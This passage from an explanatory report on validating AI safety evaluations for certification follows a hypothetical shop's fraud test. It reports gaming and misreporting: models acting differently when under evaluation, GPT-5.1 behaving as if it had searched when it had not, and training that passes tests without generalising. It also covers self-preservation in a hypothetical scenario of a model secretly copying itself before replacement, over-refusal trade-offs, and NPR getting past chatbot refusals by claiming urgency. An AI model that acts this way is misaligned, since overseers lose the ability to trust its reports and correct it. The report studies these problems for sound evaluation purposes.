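Suppose an item response model predicts that an assistant will refuse each of ten blatant requests (the easy items) with a probability of 90% and each of ten subtle requests (the hard items) with a probability of 30%. One assistant refuses nine blatant requests and three subtle ones, which gives an l_z of 0.0. Another refuses five blatant requests and seven subtle ones. Its total is also 12, but its l_z is −5.0, and it would be worth investigating why it refused more of the subtle requests than the blatant ones.

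Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items. They used the system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and had to be as cautious as possible, either on every item, only in their weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the cutoff to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. It then flagged 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of the runs with caution on every item, where a model looks much like one that is simply safer.

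To catch those runs, the researchers compared the model's result on a 40-item test with its earlier result. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, and the two checks together found 94–97% of each kind. The comparison works only if the earlier result reflected the model's usual behaviour. If the shop's assistant was more cautious in both the March and June tests than it is in use, the comparison will show no change.

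If five of 100 systems become cautious in one category during a test, a check with these rates would flag four or five of them but also nine or ten of the other 95, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. A system that doesn't change its behaviour during the test can still have an odd pattern because its developer worked hard on one hazard. A flag should therefore lead to a closer reading of the responses, not to failed certification.

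All these models followed an instruction to be cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection, which might be much harder to catch. The shop also could not run the check alone, because the item difficulties have to come from results for many other assistants.

### Answers about conduct and conduct itself

A weak version of the shop's test would describe a customer who wants to redirect somebody else's parcel and ask the assistant whether it would agree. The assistant would almost certainly say no. That answer shows what the assistant says about redirecting parcels, but not what it would do with the redirection tool the shop has given it.

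*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises a large group of tests of this kind. These tests typically give a model a short description of a hypothetical situation, often with fixed options, and use its single reply as a sign of how safe or ethical it is. One item from the TrustLLM collection casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing a child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Picking the second option shows that the model can identify the answer people want.

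To get from such a reply to the behaviour of an agent, a tester has to assume that the reply predicts what the same model does once it has tools and software around it, and that behaviour in some situations predicts behaviour in others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption. They argue that a questionnaire differs from an agent's work in four respects:

- An agent receives a long stream of mixed information, while a questionnaire gives a few sentences with the relevant facts picked out.
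- An agent acts through tools and can do many things that nobody listed, while a questionnaire usually offers a few options.
- An agent's actions change its surroundings, and it has to respond to the results. A questionnaire usually ends after one reply.
- The surrounding software structures how an agent reasons and plans.

Their example is a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model is told that a newer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. In the realistic version, it sees lunch plans, office gossip, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. To copy itself, it would have to work out that the update concerns it, think of copying itself, and find the files. It might never think of doing so, and the questionnaire could then make it look more dangerous than it is. It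 might also do something worse that was not among the questionnaire's options.

A questionnaire of this kind also relies on the model to predict its own behaviour and report the prediction honestly. People are often poor at this, and there is no obvious reason to trust a model more.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their reasons and evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. In Gringras's experiment, two of three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a point, but the models were still answering written questions, so the experiment did not test whether answers predict actions. Models that give worse answers may still tend to act worse, even if their answers do not accurately predict individual actions. Psychologists accept questionnaires about extraversion because the answers correlate with how outgoing people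 are. A tester who wants to use a questionnaire to support a safety claim has to show a similar correlation.

The shop can check this cheaply by asking the assistant what it would do in each of 100 situations, then putting it in each one with a simulated refund tool. If the assistant says it would refuse a refund in 98 cases but issues one in 12 of those, its answers are no basis for a certificate. If its answers match its actions in all 100, that is good evidence that they predict what it will do in these situations, provided it did not recognise the simulation.

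The criticism applies to what people conclude from a questionnaire. If a developer wants to know whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, a questionnaire may be a good test.

### The chatbot election test

A tester can also test the wrong system. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the firm Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven AI products for a non-profit, Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of the answers, the errors could lead a voter to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Claude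 got one question in three wrong, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic objected that part of the study used its developer interface, which other companies' programs use to send requests to Claude. Some of the model's safeguards may not have been active there. The non-profit replied that it had checked answers from the interface against answers from the website and found them comparable.

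Anthropic's objection is plausible, because a consumer product usually adds instructions and filters that the developer interface leaves out. The company also said that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. But the objection concerns what could have happened, while the non-profit had at least compared the website and the developer interface. The strength of that comparison depends on how many questions were asked. With 50 questions through each route and an error rate of about a third, the 95% margin on the difference is roughly 18 points, so a website with an error rate of 20% could easily have looked comparable. With 1,000 questions each, the margin would be about four points.

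A tester can avoid having to argue that behaviour in the test carries over to use by testing the product itself, through the same kind of account its users have. If only the developer interface is practical, the tester should run many of the same items through both routes and decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a related check for whether a hosted model still behaves like the one a tester examined. They compare its results, item by item, with stored results and allow for the normal disagreement between repeated runs. With 500 items and 16 hosted services, this check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

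The product can also change during the test. In States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how AI products answer voters' questions, Google AI began returning lists of links instead of summaries around 2 February 2026, more often for election questions than for others. An average of the results from before and after that date would not describe how the product behaved in either period.

NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, four gave lists of candidates to users who described themselves as liberal or conservative. Telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry overcame most of the refusals. OpenAI replied that such an experiment does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations with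 Claude in one week in late September.

That percentage measures how rarely people asked, not what Claude did when they asked. NPR's results count against a claim that Claude does not recommend candidates, however rare the requests are. The frequency does matter for a claim about how many voters get such recommendations, but a week in September is a poor sample for estimating it. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Most of these people wanted information, but users were much more likely to ask for help choosing in less prominent contests, such as judicial races.

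### Compare the test with outcomes in use

Criterion evidence is the most direct way to find out whether a test result holds in practice. The shop first has to choose an outcome to compare with the test result. The share of fraudulent conversations in which the assistant helped is much closer to the claim than total fraud losses, which would be a poor choice because they also depend on thieves, couriers and the Christmas season.

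Fraud investigators should judge the real conversations without knowing the assistant's test result or seeing the LLM judge's marks. If they know the assistant passed, they may give it the benefit of the doubt. The shop also should not use the test's LLM judge to measure the unsafe rate in real use. If the judge misses unsafe help when the assistant gives it politely, it will miss it both in the test and in real use, and the two unsafe rates will agree because of a shared mistake.

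Fraud is rare, which makes the outcome hard to measure. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations in three months, and 500 of them reveal a fraudulent purpose. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of those. If the assistant refused all five, its unsafe rate in such conversations could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

A filter that picks out suspicious conversations makes fraud attempts much easier to find. Suppose it flags 2,000 conversations, and investigators find 400 fraud attempts among them, with 14 unsafe responses. That rate of 3.5% is almost the same as the 3.6% that the shop's test gave when weighted by known attempts. But the filter may miss the polite and gradual attempts on which the assistant does worst. The investigators therefore also read a random 2,000 of the 98,000 conversations that the filter did not flag, and find two more attempts. Since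 they read one in 49 of the unflagged conversations, the filter probably missed about 98 attempts.

If the assistant refused both missed attempts, the estimated unsafe rate is 14 in 498, or 2.8%. If it helped with one of them, the estimate is (14 + 49) in 498, or 12.7%. A single conversation moves the estimate by about ten percentage points, so the shop cannot yet say that the test agrees with real use. The shop should use the two missed attempts to improve the filter, and read more of the unflagged conversations.

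### Systems that fail and never reach users

A certifier with results for many assistants can check whether those with higher unsafe rates in the test also have higher unsafe rates in use. But the assistants that failed the test never went into use, so the certifier has outcomes only for the ones that passed. Their test results are similar, which lowers the correlation between the test rates and the rates in use. Colleges have the same problem when they check whether an entrance exam predicts grades, since they never see the grades of applicants they rejected.

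Statisticians have a correction for this. If r is the correlation among the systems in use, and k is the standard deviation of test results among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those in use, the estimated correlation for all applicants is:

r_all = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

Suppose r is 0.30, and the standard deviation of test results is three times as large among all applicants as among those that passed. The corrected correlation is 0.9 / √1.72, or about 0.69. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line, outcomes vary equally around it at every test score, and the test alone decided which assistants went into use. Unsafe rates near zero probably break the second assumption, since they have little room to vary. The corrected value is therefore a rough estimate, and the certifier should publish the uncorrected 0.30 next to it.

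Replaying old conversations avoids part of the problem. The tester takes real conversations, removes the assistant's last response, has another assistant write a new one, and asks people to judge it. No customer sees the new responses, so the tester can include assistants that failed. OpenAI researchers used a method like this on GPT-5 series models in 2025. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

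Replay also makes the test harder for the assistant to recognise, because the conversations are real. But a customer's later messages depended on what the old assistant said, so a replayed conversation becomes unrealistic once the new assistant would have taken a different course. The tester also has to simulate the refund tool and needs a lawful basis for using the customers' messages.

### Systems that are known to differ

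A tester who has no outcome data from use can at least check that the test separates systems that should differ. Psychologists call this known-groups evidence. For example, people in treatment for depression should score higher on a depression questionnaire than people who have never had depression. This evidence is weaker than criterion evidence because the tester chooses the groups and assumes they differ.

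*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a Norwegian public agency that wants to know which of several models is safest when nobody has made a suitable safety benchmark in Norwegian. In the paper's tool, SimpleAudit, one language model plays the user for several turns, the tested model responds, and a judge rates how serious any failure is. SimpleAudit converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

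The researchers compared ordinary models with "abliterated" copies, in which the internal feature that leads to refusals has been disabled and other abilities are largely intact. With their strongest local models as auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00 for the smallest and largest models and 0.98 for the middle one. With other reliable combinations, it was at least 0.89. The tested model explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did.

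These results are very good, but they come from repeated runs of three pairs of models, all from the Qwen3.5 family, on eight scenarios. The score was fairly stable. For ordinary models, averages of nine runs differed from the average of ten by about 0.9 points, though some of that agreement is automatic because the nine runs were among the ten.

Gautam and colleagues say this shows that the scores respond to the tested model and not just to noise, but that it does not prove construct validity. They rule out using the scores as certification. When they compared two models for public-sector use, Borealis and Gemma 3, which one was safer depended on the kind of scenario and the measure of risk.

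A test can separate such extreme groups and still be unreliable near a pass mark. Suppose the shop's assistant has a true unsafe rate of 4% and a copy without refusals has a rate of 80%. Almost any test would distinguish them. But on a test of 200 unrelated items, an assistant with a true rate of 6% would score at least as well as the one with 4% about one time in five.

A bad test can also pass this check. For example, a scorer that looks only for the word "sorry" would separate the two groups very well, because the word would rarely appear in the output of a model that never refuses.

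Smaller known differences would be more informative. The shop could send a random 3% of requests to the copy without refusals and the rest to its normal assistant. The expected unsafe rate would rise from 4% to about 6.3%, and the shop could measure how often its test detects the increase. This is still easier than detecting a slightly unsafe assistant, because the copy's failures are blatant and spread over all the items, while a slightly unsafe assistant probably fails on the polite and ambiguous requests that judges find difficult.

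### METR's review of a low-risk claim

A method can reach a correct conclusion even if it could not have shown otherwise, and this matters most when the risks are severe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour.

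METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

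An example shows why that doubt is serious. Suppose a method reports "low risk" in 90% of cases where the risk is low, but also in 70% of cases where it is high. Someone who was 80% sure that the risk was low before reading a "low risk" report should be only about 84% sure afterwards. The risk may well be low, but the report is weak evidence for it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but did neither. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI systems that speed up AI research, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

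A claim of low risk that depends on limited capabilities has to be argued again for each more capable model, even if the behavioural test results are the same. Similarly, while the shop's assistant can refund only £50, a successful fraudster cannot take much in one conversation, however inclined the assistant is to help. A certifier who relied on that limit should state it in the certificate.

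## Set the pass mark and work out the error rates

The electronics shop's pass mark has been 5% so far, and nobody has given a reason for it. An assistant with a measured unsafe rate of 4% passes at that mark but would fail at 3%. Even if the measurement is good, the certificate means little unless somebody can justify the mark.

### What the Standards require

Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, reproduce the requirements for pass marks from the 1999 edition of the Standards, which the 2014 edition keeps with small changes. The developer must document the reasons for a pass mark and how it was set. If the mark depends on experts' opinions, the record should describe their qualifications and training, whether they decided independently, and how closely they agreed. Where feasible, the mark should also be based on data that relate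 scores to relevant outcomes. In licensing, the mark must follow from what the occupation requires, and the licensing body must not adjust it to control how many people pass. A certifier would break this rule by relaxing a mark from 1% to 5% because no assistant on the market had met 1%.

The developer should also report the standard error near the mark and estimate how many test takers would get the same verdict twice. Suppose the shop's assistant has a true unsafe rate of 4% and takes two tests, each with 200 new, unrelated items. It has a 72% chance of getting below 5% on each test, so the two verdicts agree only about 60% of the time. Zieky and Perie point out in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. The real figure is probably below 60%, because the judge and the wording may change too.

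### From a borderline candidate to a tolerable harm

In the Angoff method, each judge imagines a borderline test taker, someone only just good enough to pass, and estimates their chance of answering each question correctly. The sum of these estimates is that judge's pass mark. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three questions give a pass mark of 1.8 out of 3. In the bookmark method, the organisers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, and each judge places a bookmark where a borderline test taker's chance of answering correctly drops below a set level, usually two-thirds. Zieky and Perie recommend 10 to 15 judges, who make a first estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then revise it.

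They add that even a perfect panel could not discover a true mark, because any mark depends on the judges' values. It can also depend on their worries about the consequences. Katz's *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* describes a study in which the judges who set the lowest marks had been thinking about the testing requirements of an American education law, while those who set higher marks had not. A panel that knows which companies will lose their certificates could be just as lenient.

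Nobody has the experience of borderline-safe assistants that teachers have of borderline pupils, and a request that looks easy to refuse may be hard for a model to refuse. A more serious problem is that both methods excuse failures on hard questions. That is reasonable for a pupil who cannot solve the last equation on the paper, but if an assistant gives away a customer's home address, the customer is in the same danger whether the request was crude or subtle.

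A panel for a safety test should therefore estimate how often people could tolerate each kind of failure. It needs investigators who know the consequences of a failure and some of the customers who would suffer them. The panel also has to decide how to combine its members' estimates. If five judges would tolerate rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.5%, but the one lenient judge raises the mean to 1.4%, nearly three times the median.

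### Three bases for a pass mark

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority publicly set an acceptable failure rate and the conditions it covers. A sampling test is then used to determine whether a system meets that rate. The developer should not choose the rate, although the AI Act lets providers define their own thresholds. Levy and Perl multiply the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, and require the sum of these products to stay below the acceptable rate.

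The shop could derive its mark in a similar way. It has about 2,000 fraudulent conversations a year, and each successful fraud costs at most £50. If the authority considers losses of £1,000 a year tolerable, then 2,000 × p × £50 = £1,000, where p is the tolerable success rate, so p is 1%. Meeting this mark should keep losses within £1,000 a year if the test represents real conversations and the other figures are right. If fraud attempts doubled, the tolerable rate would halve.

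Levy and Perl use the example of a car's automatic braking system, with a limit borrowed from aviation of one failure in a billion hours. The example is a proof of concept with no results from a real system, but it shows how demanding a pass mark can be. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples to show a failure rate below one in a billion with 99% confidence, even if none of them failed. Their method excludes deliberate attacks, so it would need changes to suit a fraud test.

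The EU code of practice allows a new model to be compared with an approved one, and MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark bases its grades on a comparison with a reference model. A good result lets evaluators conclude that the new model is at most a stated margin worse than the reference, but not that either model is safe enough.

A new assistant may be less safe than the old one even if a test finds no significant difference between them. If each gives 8 unsafe responses to 200 items, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3.8 to +3.8 percentage points, so the new one could be nearly four points worse. Showing that it is at most one point worse would take about 4,750 items per assistant, for an 80% chance of success if the two are equally safe. Using the same items for both can reduce this number. Detecting an improvement also takes a large sample. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What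 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

The reference should stay the same from one release to the next. If each version is allowed to be half a point worse than the one before, the tenth update could leave the assistant five points worse than the original.

**Expert judgement.** Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises, and counted responses rated below "Good" as inadequate. They estimate that 4.2% of teenagers' ChatGPT conversations about non-suicidal self-injury fall below this line for empathy and understanding. Experts also helped set weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for four levels of severity. A pass mark based on expert judgement can show what share of responses falls short of a professional standard, but not how many teenagers came to harm, and somebody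 still has to decide whether 4.2% is acceptable. An LLM judge rated the responses and matched expert judgements on 77% of only 30 sampled items, so its true agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

### How many items the shop needs

Suppose the certifier adopts the 1% mark and wants 95% confidence. An assistant whose true unsafe rate is exactly 1% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent items without a failure, which falls below 5% at 299 items. The certifier can therefore require 299 items without a failure, and an assistant with a true rate of 1% or more would pass less than 5% of the time.

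The same calculation works for other marks. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns controllers trained by trial and error, requires 45 runs without a failure for a mark of 5% at 90% confidence. A mark of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take 29,956 items, but the largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. For very rare and severe harms, a certifier will need other evidence, such as limits on what the system can do.

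The certifier can also allow some failures if the test is longer. This table shows how often assistants with different true rates would pass:

| Items | Failures allowed | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 0 | 1% | 9% | 62% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 473 | 3 | 30% | 79% | over 99% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 5% | 57% | over 99% |
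| 1,693 | 10 | 5% | 77% | over 99% |

An assistant with a true rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, fails the 299-item test 78% of the time. Even one with a rate of 0.1% fails about a quarter of the time. The report should therefore say that a fail means only that the test has not shown the rate to be below 1%, and that the true rate may still be below 1%.

The three rows with 473 items show the trade-off for a test of fixed length. Allowing three failures instead of one lets many more good assistants pass, but it raises the chance of a wrong pass from 5% to 30%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends limiting both errors before choosing the number of test cases. To give an assistant with a 0.5% failure rate a 90% chance of passing and keep the risk of a wrong pass at 5%, the shop would need about 2,550 items and could allow 17 failures.

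By this standard, the original result of eight failures in 200 items does not show that the failure rate is below 5%. The certifier could allow at most four failures in 200 items.

### What the 5% does not promise

Even with a 5% risk of a wrong pass, more than 5% of certificates can be wrong, because that share also depends on who applies. Suppose 80 applicants have a true rate of 1% and 20 have a true rate of 0.5%. The 299-item test would pass about four of the 80 and four or five of the 20, so nearly half the certificates would go to assistants that do not meet the mark. The 1,693-item test would also pass about four of the 80 but about 15 of the 20, so about a fifth of the certificates would be wrong.

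The certifier also has to decide how serious each kind of error is, and Kaur shows how to turn that judgement into a sample size. If an authority regards a wrong pass as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, it should require 915 items without a failure. But an assistant with a failure rate of 0.5% would have only about a 1% chance of passing. The authority would avoid nearly all wrong passes by rejecting nearly every assistant, so it would do better with a longer test that allows some failures.

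### Related items and missed failures

These guarantees assume independent items. Suppose the shop uses 300 items from 30 templates, with the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example. Failures then tend to cluster, so a bad assistant is more likely to show no failures on the test. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered results, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% passes about 27% of the time instead of 5%. Bringing this back to 5% would take 700 items from 70 templates.

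The effective sample size is a quick way to spot a problem, but it doesn't give an exact error rate. Here it is 81, which would suggest a wrong-pass rate of 44%. Because this method is inexact, Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly.

A judge that misses unsafe responses also weakens the guarantee. If it catches only 80% of them, an assistant with a true unsafe rate of 1% appears to have a rate of 0.8%, and its chance of passing the 299-item test rises from 5% to 9%. The shop would need 373 items to bring that chance back down to 5%. False alarms can make safe assistants fail. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and nobody checks the flags, even a perfect assistant has only a 0.2% chance of passing the original test.

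### One mark or one for each category

The 1,693-item test allows ten failures. If all ten occur among 50 requests for another customer's data, the assistant passes with an overall unsafe rate of 0.6%, even though it gives away data in a fifth of those conversations.

A compensatory rule lets good results in one category make up for bad results in another. Zieky and Perie note that a combined score is usually more reliable because it uses more questions. They consider compensatory rules sensible for many school subjects, but not for a test of English in which excellent reading would hide an inability to speak. In the shop's case, refusing to write phishing emails does not make up for disclosing a customer's address.

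Weighting by exposure does not solve this. If a category makes up 1% of fraud attempts, the assistant could fail half the attempts in that category and still use only half of a 1% overall limit. The authority also has to set a separate limit for that category.

Setting a separate limit for each category requires more testing. If the shop requires 299 items without a failure in each of five categories, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% in any category passes at most 5% of the time, however well it does in the others. But an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% in every category passes all five only 22% of the time. Testing 773 items per category and allowing up to three failures in each raises that chance to 96%, but requires 3,865 items in total.

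The limits can differ. The shop could combine an overall mark of 1% with a looser limit of 3% for each ordinary kind of fraud, which takes only 99 items of each kind without a failure. For disclosures, suppose there are 200 attempts a year and the authority would tolerate one success every five years. That is one success in 1,000 attempts, or a limit of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 items without a failure.

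### Repeated attempts

An assistant with a true rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-item test. If its developer may submit it five times, with new items each time, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten attempts, the chance is 40%.

Rerunning the same items can also help a developer pass, because responses vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run per prompt disagreed with the majority verdict from 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts. A developer who also sees which items failed can train the assistant on those items, and the assistant will then pass without becoming much safer.

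Choosing the best of several versions has the same effect. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 200 items each, using the original 5% mark, and all ten have a true unsafe rate of 6%. Each has a 23% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 93%. The lowest measured rate among the ten will average about 3.6%, and the developer may sincerely believe that this version is safer than the others.

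A certifier can prevent this with a few rules:

- The developer names one version before the test and may use its own tests to choose it. The certifier ignores those results and tests that version on new, secret items.
- The certifier fixes the number of items, the allowed failures and the number of attempts in advance. For up to three attempts with a total wrong-pass risk of 5%, each attempt needs 408 items without a failure.
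- After a fail, the developer has to explain what it changed, and the next attempt uses new items.
- The developer discloses every attempt, including abandoned ones and those with other certifiers. Otherwise it can simply apply elsewhere.

The number of items should be fixed in advance, because even a small extension after seeing the result raises the risk of a wrong pass. Suppose a 299-item test allows no failures, one occurs, and the certifier adds 174 items because the table allows one failure in 473. Either test alone has a 5% risk of a wrong pass, but extending the first into the second after a failure raises the risk to 7.6%.

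Repeated testing can also cause good assistants to lose their certificates. Levy and Perl write that a re-test either confirms or defeats the original certificate, but a failed re-test may be bad luck. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% that takes the 299-item test every month has only a 3% chance of passing all twelve in a year. A certifier who tests that often should use a longer test that allows some failures, and decide beforehand what happens after a single failed test. For example, the assistant could take a larger test on new items and be restricted until the result is known.

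## Examine what using the test for compliance does

Once a certificate depends on the fraud test, the shop's developers train the assistant to pass, its managers may stop checking refunds by hand, and a smaller shop that cannot afford the test may give up its chatbot. The unsafe rate does not measure these effects. The Standards list evidence about such effects as one of the five sources of validity evidence, and theorists argue about it more than about the other four.

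### Whether effects belong to validity

Samuel Messick held that judging validity means judging the actions people base on scores as well as the inferences they draw, so the effects of those actions matter. Lorrie Shepard agrees, arguing that evaluating a use of a test requires asking whether that use does what its supporters promised. In Kane's algebra example, that means asking whether the remedial course works.

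James Popham, another American testing specialist, agreed with Messick's followers in 1997 that test developers and users should study the effects of testing, but he thought that calling those effects part of validity would confuse people about what the word means. Borsboom and colleagues go further and define validity causally, which makes what anyone does with the scores irrelevant to it. For example, a thermometer still measures temperature if a hospital uses it to turn feverish patients away.

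The Standards take a position between these. An unwanted effect counts against validity if it arises from a flaw in the measurement (construct under-representation or construct-irrelevant variance). Otherwise it is a policy matter that decision-makers still have to weigh. Their example is a hiring test that two groups pass at different rates. If the groups differ in a skill that the job needs, the difference alone does not make the test less valid. But the test is less valid if it demands advanced reading for a job that hardly involves any. Messick drew much the same distinction, so the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply.

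Suppose certification leads the electronics shop to stop serving customers in Polish. If the LLM judge wrongly flags harmless Polish replies, the measurement is flawed, and the certifier should fix the judge. If the assistant really does help with more fraud in Polish, the test has worked, and the authority has to decide whether losing the Polish service is acceptable.

A regulator needs the evidence whichever side is right, because it has to decide whether to use the test, and a harmful effect of policy can be as good a reason to stop as a bad measurement. It also cannot tell which kind of effect it faces until somebody investigates. Even under Borsboom's definition, using the test for compliance can affect its validity. If developers discover that an apologetic tone lowers the unsafe rate and train for it, the scores start to vary with tone, and a test that was valid last year may no longer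 be valid.

### Decide in advance what to watch

Before it issues the first certificate, the certifier should list the benefits it intends and the harms it can foresee, and name who would bear each one. It should ask those people too, since customers and small shops will think of harms that its own staff overlook. Each effect then needs an indicator, a measurement from before the requirement starts, a review date, and a result that would make the certifier act. With invented thresholds and a review after one year, the plan for the fraud test might look like this:

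| Possible effect | Who bears it | Indicator | Result that requires action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants help with less fraud (the intended benefit) | Shops and defrauded customers | Investigators' reviews of real conversations | No fall |
| Developers train for the test | Shops and defrauded customers | Results of a separate audit | The audit improves less than half as much as the test |
| Assistants refuse honest requests | Honest customers | Share of harmless look-alike requests refused | A rise of over 2 percentage points |
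| Shops rely on the certificate and check less | Shops and defrauded customers | Share of refunds that staff check | A fall of over a quarter |
| Polish speakers get worse service | Polish-speaking customers | Unsafe rate and refusals of honest requests, by language | Either rate is twice the English one |
| Small shops drop out | Small shops and their customers | Applications by size of shop | Small shops' share halves |

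The plan should also specify how the certifier will respond to the results. If a review finds harms, the certifier could first correct the test or the rules around it, then withdraw the requirement if a second review is no better. If the reviews were large enough to detect the intended benefit but did not find it, there is little reason to keep imposing the costs.

An indicator can change for reasons other than the requirement, such as a new language model that many shops adopt at once. The certifier can allow for this by introducing the requirement in two stages. Suppose refusals of honest requests rise from 2% to 6% among shops in the first stage, and from 2% to 3% over the same months among those still waiting. The requirement probably accounts for about three of the four percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to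 believe if the certifier assigned shops to stages at random.

### Training aimed at the test

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more simply as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, who introduced the distinction between internal and external validity, made a similar point in the 1970s about social indicators such as test scores and crime figures. In what is now called Campbell's law, he added that using an indicator to make decisions also distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. For example, a developer who spends a month on the five kinds of fraud in the test has a month less to work on the kinds it omits.

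David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, apply them to language models in a survey of 373 studies, which covers both benchmarks and the reward signals that developers use in training. For the shop, the mechanisms could work as follows:

- Regressional: the version with the lowest measured unsafe rate owes part of its result to luck, so its true rate is usually higher.
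- Extremal: among assistants with unsafe rates between 2% and 10%, a lower rate may reflect a better eye for fraud, but an assistant at 0% may simply refuse every question about refunds.
- Causal: the developer trains for something that tends to accompany safe behaviour but does not produce it, such as the apologetic tone.
- Adversarial: somebody who knows how the test works exploits it, for example by training on leaked items.

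Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone does not show which mechanism caused it. This matters because different mechanisms need different remedies. New items will expose a version that passed by luck or by memorising the old ones, but an assistant that refuses everything will pass any number of new fraud items.

The clearest experimental evidence comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows up the company's blackmail experiment, which used fictional dilemmas. Training older Claude models on cases like those in the test improved their results on the test but not in separate audits. Anyone who saw only the test results would have concluded that the models had become safer in general.

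Other training generalised much better. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model did not face the dilemmas itself in this training, yet its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. A very low score can therefore come from training that generalises or from training that mostly teaches the test, and a certifier cannot tell which from the score. The certifier should ask the developer what the training data contained and how closely it resembled the test.

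The certifier should also run its own audit, using scenarios that the developer never sees, written by other people in a different format. Suppose retraining cuts the shop's unsafe rate from 6% to 1% on the certified test but only from 6% to 5% in the audit, and each of the four rates comes from 1,000 new, unrelated items. The improvement is four percentage points larger on the test than in the audit, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.6, so most of the gain has not carried over to the audit.

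An audit is still a test, and Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". If the certifier required a pass in the audit for certification, developers would start training for the audit as well. It is better to use the audit to judge the test, and to change the scenarios often.

### Honest requests that the assistant refuses

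An assistant that refuses every request has an unsafe rate of 0% but is useless. Real models show a milder form of this problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless requests that resembled them. The correlations ranged from −0.67 to −0.77, so the two abilities share 45% to 59% of their variance.

The remainder allows for models that do well on both. The two benchmarks in the study's "contextual harm" group also did not show the trade-off. A developer may therefore be able to reduce unsafe responses without turning honest customers away, but a test made up only of harmful requests gives it no incentive to do so.

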